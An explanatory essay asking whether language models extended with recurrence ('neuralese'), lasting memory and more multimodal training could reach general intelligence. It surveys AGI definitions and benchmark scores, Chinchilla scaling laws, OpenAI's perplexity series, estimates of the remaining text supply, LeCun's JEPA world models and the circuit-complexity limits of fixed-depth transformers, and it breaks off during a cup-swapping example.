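# Could large language models with recurrence and long-term memory reach artificial general intelligence?

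## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that a capable person can. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the usual candidates for becoming AGI, but researchers disagree about what they still lack. Some expect that more training and a few additions that engineers already understand in outline will be enough, while others expect that at least one missing ability will require a new idea. The two additions discussed most often are recurrence, which feeds a network's internal state back into it so that it can compute for longer, and long-term memory.

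### How a large language model works

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 of them. Many current models also take in images and sound. Each token enters the network as a list of several thousand numbers and passes through a fixed stack of layers. Almost all of these models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step that mixes in information from earlier tokens and another step that transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

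What the layers compute depends on the weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections. Developers first set them by pretraining. The network receives text from the internet and books, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text, where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual token xₜ. Because the whole text is known in advance, the computer can work on all positions at once, which keeps training practical.

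Later training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at tasks are scored and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can do the scoring, for instance by running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models trained this way write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

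After training, a deployed model's weights normally do not change, however many people use it. Any new information it uses must fit in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at one time. The model can get better at a task from examples in that window, which is called in-context learning, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. Many products save notes to files and load them in later sessions, but this does not change the weights.

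### The claim and its parts

The claim has three parts: multimodal scaling, recurrence and consolidation. Multimodal scaling means training larger networks on more text, images and video. Consolidation means moving what the model learned in its context window into a lasting store, above all its weights. A researcher can accept one part and doubt the others, and success with one does little to prove the rest.

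*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) contains an explicit version of the claim. Its scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the chatbots of 2025 to systems that surpass people at all tasks. Some of the progress comes from scale. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸. In January 2027 the company updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. In March, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 working as researchers, the company develops "neuralese recurrence and memory" and builds the technique into Agent-3.

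Neuralese is meant to remove a bottleneck in the transformer. When the network processes a new token, its layers can use what they computed for earlier tokens, but results from a late layer reach an early layer only through the token the model wrote. Reasoning that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through written tokens. One token out of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single 16-bit number inside the network. Neuralese instead feeds the whole list of internal numbers back to the early layers. With 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the capacity is 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a more cautious figure of potentially over 1,000 times. Both figures are upper limits on what the channel could carry, and only experiments can show how much useful content it would carry.

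In the scenario, Agent-3's memory is a bundle of vectors (lists of numbers) rather than the text notes that earlier agents kept. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others serve all the agents of one person, company or occupation. These banks can sit outside the model's weights, whereas Agent-2's daily updates change its weights. "Lasting memory" therefore covers two mechanisms, and evidence that one works would not show that the other does.

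When they wrote, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into a frontier model, though researchers at Meta had published an implementation in 2024. They guess that the gain didn't justify the less efficient training. With ordinary text, a model can train on every position in a sentence at once, but with neuralese, the vector that should accompany the second word doesn't exist until the network has processed the first. The positions must therefore be processed in order, which leaves expensive chips partly idle. They forecast that the trade-off would improve by April 2027, because techniques would get better and post-training would make up a larger share of all training.

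*AI 2027* also allows that this may not happen, and that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English. Video has only a small role in its account, which relies more on synthetic data, recordings of people doing long tasks, and reinforcement learning on games, code and research problems. The paper therefore supports the case for additions of known kinds, but gives weaker support to the idea that language models lack images and video.

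### Four positions

Unqualified claims that scaling alone is enough are hard to find. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came close in November 2026 when he wrote that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). The term "plumbing" is broad and might well include a memory system.

Kokotajlo and colleagues hold that scaling plus additions of known kinds would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, apparently agrees. In an August 2025 interview, he spoke of "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now" when discussing continual learning, which is the ability to learn from new experience throughout use without losing earlier abilities (quoted in Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

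Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think that AGI requires a different way of learning. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has ruled out reaching human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Both now have start-ups that pursue alternatives.

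The most sweeping position is that the approach fails in principle. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, comes closest to it, arguing that current kinds of deep neural networks are by their nature poor candidates for AGI, which is weaker than saying they could never achieve it. Sublime also takes AGI to mean a superintelligent agent that would do any human intellectual task faster and better than humans, a more demanding definition than most participants in the dispute use.

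Here, "the engineering view" means the belief that scaling is enough, with or without known additions, and "the limits view" means the belief that at least one required ability needs a qualitatively new idea.

### A working test

People can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the next step is "just engineering". It helps to assess each missing ability separately, using a test fixed in advance. A gap is an engineering gap if a known mechanism already partly closes it and improves with more effort or computing power. It is fundamental if no such mechanism is known, or if one has been proven impossible.

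Khoja and Hiscott have already sorted the advances that AGI still requires into business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They forecast how big each step will be, whereas the working test depends on what has already been shown to work, so the two can classify the same gap differently. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, fifteen months later, scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. That was an engineering gap by either standard. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell a physically plausible video from an implausible one, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not have been surprised to see ordinary engineering bring large gains there too, and they may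 have been right. But at that date the scores gave little sign of a mechanism that partly worked, so under the working test this would not have counted as an engineering gap.

A breakthrough can close a gap that was not fundamental. The reasoning models of 2024, for example, combined written intermediate reasoning with reinforcement learning, both of which already existed.

The test can mislead in two ways. A mechanism may improve for years and then level off below human performance, so the shape of the curve matters as well as its direction. And "no known mechanism" describes what is known in a particular year, so one good paper can overturn it, whereas a proof holds as long as its assumptions match the systems people build.

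### Definitions of AGI

Estimating how far away AGI is requires a definition of it, and people use the term loosely in public. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Huang for not defining his terms, and Marcus for arguing from a list of requirements he had named in a bet, which was stricter than the definition he had helped write.

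*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, gives the most detailed definition in circulation. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. It builds on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. It scores ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, and specifies tasks for each, many of them adapted from tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI.

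| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

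The zeros for memory storage matter most for the claim about consolidation. Neither model earned a point on any of the three groups of tasks, which test everyday recall, such as the name of a person the model met yesterday, the ending of a draft from the day before, or an address mentioned that morning. Storage has its own row partly because Hendrycks and colleagues separated it from retrieval. Older versions of the theory have a single factor for long-term storage and retrieval, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out in mapping the ten abilities back onto the theory. On a combined scale, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 for memory, which is poor but less stark.

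The zero also depends on a judgement about what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use one strength to cover for a weakness, such as a huge context window in place of stored experience. They consider this inefficient and say it fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. But an assistant that saves notes can recall an address it was given the day before, and the framework leaves the grading to whoever applies it, so two fair-minded graders could differ by several points on this row.

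Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that, when the points are added up, a system could reach 90% with no memory storage at all and still have crippling amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same results so that weak abilities lower the total more. GPT-5 scores 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on the four kinds of working memory, an ordinary average of 43.8. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores' product, is given as 1.9. Strictly it should be zero, so the calculation evidently replaces the 0 with a tiny number. The choice between the two averages depends on how far one ability can make up for another.

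No official scores for later models have appeared. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score therefore applies to a model from August 2025 and doesn't show how far current models are from AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much harder standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A well-educated adult would fail this standard in nearly every occupation. However, the standard does not restrict how the system does the work. A system that did a tax lawyer's work with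 the help of note files and search would pass, even if Hendrycks and colleagues scored it zero for memory storage. Memory still matters indirectly, because many jobs require people to get to know a client or a body of code over months.

Other definitions have more specific problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the one behind a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to complete long projects or make new scientific discoveries. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used "AIs at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader objected that this definition depends entirely on how "virtually" is interpreted. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered a threshold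 of $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

In a dispute about memory and learning, the most useful definitions of general intelligence require a system to learn new work as well as perform it. A model could pass a test of finished work alone by using what it absorbed in training, so the test would not show whether the model can consolidate what it learns afterward.

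### When is it no longer a language model?

Suppose a company adds recurrence, a vector memory and daily weight updates to a language model, and the result is generally intelligent. People could still disagree about whether a language model had reached general intelligence, because some could argue that the system stopped being one when the vector memory was added. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, the result can't settle their dispute.

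The boundary is already blurred. The technology writer Ben Thompson defined AGI in September 2026 as AI that learns continuously, and denied that current language models do so. Reece (2026), a software developer, accepted the definition but found his coding assistant's memory, seven megabytes of small text files, "almost indistinguishable from learning". The software around a model, its harness, can matter as much as the files. Buntz (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning state between calls. *Real AGI*, an essay on an online forum, calls such assemblies "language model cognitive architectures" and says they should have reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning. It describes each of these as relatively easy to add, compared with developing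 the language model itself.

One reasonable rule is to call a system a developed language model if a network pretrained to predict tokens supplies most of its knowledge and reasoning, and the additions extend how long it can compute or how much it can retain. Agent-3 qualifies under this rule, although it no longer thinks in words. LeCun's proposed design does not, because it predicts compressed summaries of what it perceives rather than tokens or pixels. The agents that Sutton wants to build don't qualify either, because they would learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Companies are moving toward models that start from pretraining but then go through so much reinforcement learning that most of what they can do comes from trial and error. The rule doesn't clearly determine at what point in that shift a model should stop being called a language model.

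## How far can training on existing text, images and video go?

Multimodal scaling has by far the longest experimental record of the claim's three parts. Researchers can train a series of small models, measure how well each predicts unseen text, and extrapolate to a model that would cost a thousand times as much to train.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for doing this comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted their results with

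L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the −log p that training minimises, averaged over tokens the model had not seen before. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the words "My sister's name is" don't determine the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by finite size, since a network with N weights can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by learning from a limited sample in a single pass.

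The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 ≈ 4,868 and D^0.28 ≈ 2,517, so

L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%. Doubling the text would cut the data term by 18%, but the total loss by only about 0.03. Halving the data term would take roughly twelve times as much text. Under such a law, the loss keeps falling as text is added, but each further reduction of the same size takes more text than the last.

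In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the data points behind those constants from a figure in the original paper, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, almost the same as before. But the estimated floor is higher, so the part of the loss that more weights and more text could remove shrinks by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.16.

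Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used less computing power and using it to predict the results of runs that used more. In one test, the largest predicted run used 50 times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit. The predictions became less accurate as this gap widened.

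Developers can also use the law to decide how to divide a training budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Under the corrected formula, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, had only one or two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who want a small model that is cheap to run now deliberately train it on far more text than the rule prescribes, which uses up the available text faster.

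### Loss and abilities

A lower loss does not by itself show which abilities a model has gained, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens can be predicted without any unusual ability. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in 10,000, and raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a graph.

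A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden rise in success on a task. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%.

Chinchilla shows how uneven the gains can be. DeepMind had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with the same computing power but four times as many weights and much less text. Chinchilla predicted all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection better than Gopher, and its average score on exam questions in 57 subjects was 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Yet it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of this. Still, nobody could have predicted from the loss which subjects would improve.

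### OpenAI's perplexity series

OpenAI has published a series of losses for its models, from GPT-3.5 to those of 2026. It calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss L. The scores are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They appeared in a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) dates to 22 November. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to development that are tied partly to this measure.

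The figures below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, except one for a Microsoft model. That figure comes from Microsoft's announcement, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column is e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
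| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test material is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Chinchilla's 1.94 was measured on a broad mixture of text, with different tokens, so the two series are not comparable.

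Pachocki believes that new abilities come mainly from progress on this number, and that later training draws them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and the mathematical results came at about 0.76. He concedes that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

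As thezvi reads the plot, the curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. In that flat period, GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. Much of that gain apparently came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. So a model can become far more capable while its pretraining loss hardly changes. The link between 0.76 and the mathematical results is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was improving everything else in the same months.

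Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary, which cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch would hide some real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artifact. Thezvi doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting the loss per byte of text, which depends much less on how a company cuts text into tokens. Google DeepMind researchers also object, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

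OpenAI does not know the value of E for its code. Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly near that floor, but he expects these smaller decreases to bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is a conjecture, and the curve would flatten in the same way if intelligence were levelling off too.

The steep fall in 2026 is nevertheless good evidence that pretraining could still yield gains. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation. Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left OpenAI, as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying that progress must now come from research again. The series fits that description fairly well, although research on pretraining is very different from a new way of learning.

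### How much text is left

Better training methods can get more out of a dataset, but people still have to write the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which Epoch AI later updated with figures for 2024, estimated how much text there is. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, was 3,100 trillion.

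Much of this text is of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. Training on the same text more than once partly makes up for the loss, and they assume this multiplies the effective amount of text by at most five. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

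Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to the model descriptions in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and started their projection from about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would match the stock some time between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. At 20 tokens per weight, the training run of 10²⁸ operations in *AI 2027* would need about 180 trillion tokens, more than half of the central estimate of the stock.

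### Answers to a shortage

The easiest way to extend training on existing text is to repeat it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fell quickly. Further passes lead to overfitting, in which the network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

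Developers can push that point back. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited every model to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing power. With the usual training recipe, adding weights or passes over the text eventually raised the loss. Stronger regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details, made the loss fall steadily as models grew. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. The paper estimates that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match this result, even with unlimited computing power.

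*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) formally defines the new problem as finding the lowest loss each model size can reach on a fixed number of unique tokens, U, by varying the number of passes, the learning rate and the regularisation. Reaching that loss may be impractical. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best settings can require a prohibitive number of training steps. These steps have to run one after another, so extra chips don't shorten training enough. Its largest model had 1.5 billion weights and its largest dataset 3 billion tokens, about one five-thousandth of what Llama 3 used. A fivefold saving at this scale is encouraging, but it may not hold for frontier models.

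Models can also write new training text. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the output and discard errors, leaving text that is better than the model's unfiltered output. Essays and conversations can't be checked this way. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that synthetic text also lacks the linguistic diversity of human writing, which limits its use for training general models.

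Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends much less on existing text, because the model learns from its own attempts. But a pass-or-fail verdict on a 10,000-token attempt provides at most one bit of information, and much human work has no automatic checker.

Images and video are the largest untouched supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, together about three times the text on the indexed web. They give no range for either number. These estimates measure volume, not how much a network can learn from a token's worth of video.

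### LeCun's case against token prediction

Yann LeCun thinks that the problem is what these networks learn to predict, and that more data of the same kind will therefore not solve it.

He argues that text contains too little about the physical world. In lectures he has compared a model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, they have delivered roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as tens of trillions of tokens of text. The byte count overstates how much information the child's eyes provide, since each moment looks much like the one before. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to be intelligent. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when someone carries it.

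Video would supply some of this, but LeCun objects to the obvious way of learning from it, predicting the next frame pixel by pixel. Most of what changes between frames is detail that no one could predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, and a network that must predict every pixel spends much of its capacity on it. If the network must also give a single answer, it tends to produce a blur. When a car may turn left or right, for example, the average of the two outcomes has the smallest expected error. Modern video generators avoid the blur by learning a range of possible outcomes and drawing one from it. Companies already use generative world models to make photorealistic images and to train self-driving cars, as Transformer reports. So pixel prediction can work, though critics can still argue that it wastes capacity.

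LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the answer can't recover. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer would stay on course with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, and about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, errors cluster in questions that are hard for the model. Suppose that nine answers in ten contain no errors, and each token in the tenth has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are correct instead of 37%.

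The formula also assumes that every error is final, so it describes a model that cannot correct itself. Suppose instead that after going off course, a model has a probability r of recovering at each token. In a long answer, the chance of being on course at any given point settles at r/(r + e). With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is 0.10/0.11 ≈ 91%, and it no longer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Reasoning models do go back over their steps and drop the wrong ones, and a coding assistant can run its program and see that it fails. But some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone, and a model that never detects its mistakes has an r of zero. How well real models correct themselves has to be measured, and Transformer still describes the best of them as often unreliable on long tasks with many steps.

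### Predicting summaries instead

LeCun's design for predicting compressed summaries is called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, training hides part of each clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into lists of numbers called embeddings. A second encoder does the same for the whole clip. A third network, the predictor, receives the embeddings of the visible part and the location of the gap, and predicts the embeddings of the hidden part. Training reduces the distance between these predictions and the second encoder's embeddings of the hidden part. Because training doesn't compare pixels, the encoders can leave out details such as individual leaves.

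The network could predict perfectly without learning anything if its encoders produced the same numbers for every clip. Meta's video models avoid this by making the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first and never adjusting it directly to make the prediction easier.

Actions enter through the predictor. After the encoder has learned from ordinary video, researchers freeze it and train a new predictor on recordings of robots:

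ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ combines the embedding of the current camera image with the arm's position, aₜ is the arm's next movement, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted embedding of the next image. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to estimate the results of many sequences of movements. It chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

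Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, while the predictor that handles actions learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta then ran the system on robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It reports that the system succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Since the system needed so little robot data, this result suggests that the encoder had learned something useful about objects from video alone. However, the tasks were short. Planning further ahead means feeding predictions back into the predictor, so errors accumulate in JEPA just as LeCun argues they do in language models. Replanning after each movement helps for the same reason that self-correction helps a language model.

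LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build world models of this kind that work across many domains. The hope is that a system that can predict the results of moving a cup could also, at a more abstract level, predict the results of entering a new market and break that goal into smaller steps. Transformer describes the benefit for such office work as theoretical.

### Do language models already model the world?

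Defenders of language models reply that predicting text well enough forces a network to represent what the text is about. The cleanest evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of legal moves in Othello. The network was never shown a board, but the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network was evidently using an internal representation of the board that it had learned from token prediction alone.

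Othello is a small world with exact rules, and the result does not necessarily carry over to messier ones. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models generated was legal, but the street map implied by those turns included nonexistent streets, and the models did much worse when the researchers forced detours. A network can thus predict very well with a partly wrong model of the world, and the faults may appear only when conditions change.

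Robots offer a more practical test. In 2023, Google DeepMind took networks trained on text and images from the web and trained them further to output robot movements as tokens. The result, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor. Two years later, the start-up Physical Intelligence used the same general approach for π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Both systems still needed recordings from robots, as V-JEPA 2 did, but they show that what a network learns from the web can help it act in the physical world without LeCun's architecture.

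Simple handling of objects therefore looks like an engineering gap, as spatial reasoning did on the SPACE benchmark, because known methods partly work and have been improving. In 2025, methods had not yet reached that stage on IntPhys 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if a video is physically plausible. Meta released the benchmark alongside its V-JEPA 2 model and reported that V-JEPA 2 also fell well short of people, so the failure is no stronger evidence against token prediction than against V-JEPA 2's approach.

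## What can a transformer not compute without recurrence?

More training data changes a transformer's weights but not the number of stages in its computation. A model with 100 layers carries out 100 stages of computation before each output token, whether its input is ten tokens long or 100,000. A longer input adds parallel work, because every layer processes every token, but no extra stages. If a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, the model can solve it in a single pass only if some shortcut does many of the steps at once.

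### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists study which problems have such shortcuts by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an answer. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the circuit takes when its gates work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

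The two most important classes of problems here are TC⁰ and NC¹. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate can have any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes only a few inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, so doubling the length adds a constant number of stages. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that it also contains others, but nobody has proved it.

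Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has d layers and its numbers have at most c log n bits, for some constant c. A circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

can simulate it, where d⊕ is the constant depth needed to add n such numbers approximately. For 100 layers, this is 903 + 200d⊕ at every input length.

The proof builds the circuit layer by layer. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can compute it with a lookup table. Such circuits can compute everything a layer does to individual tokens or pairs of tokens. Attention also adds up contributions from all n positions, which majority gates can do in constant depth.

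The limit on precision is loose. It allows about 20 bits (log₂ n) for a million tokens. Practical models use a fixed number of bits at every length, which is more restrictive in theory. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use. The other assumptions limit the bound more, since it concerns exact answers on inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on short inputs, and that their proof does not cover a model that reads back its own output.

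### Five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row and are swapped two at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE. Swapping positions 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. The task is to report the order after n swaps. Five cups have only 5! = 120 possible orders, so tracking the order takes very little memory, but tracking it one swap at a time takes n steps.

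A shortcut is to combine the swaps in pairs. Any two successive swaps or rearrangements amount to a single rearrangement, which a computer can look up in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. It can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, which puts the problem in NC¹.

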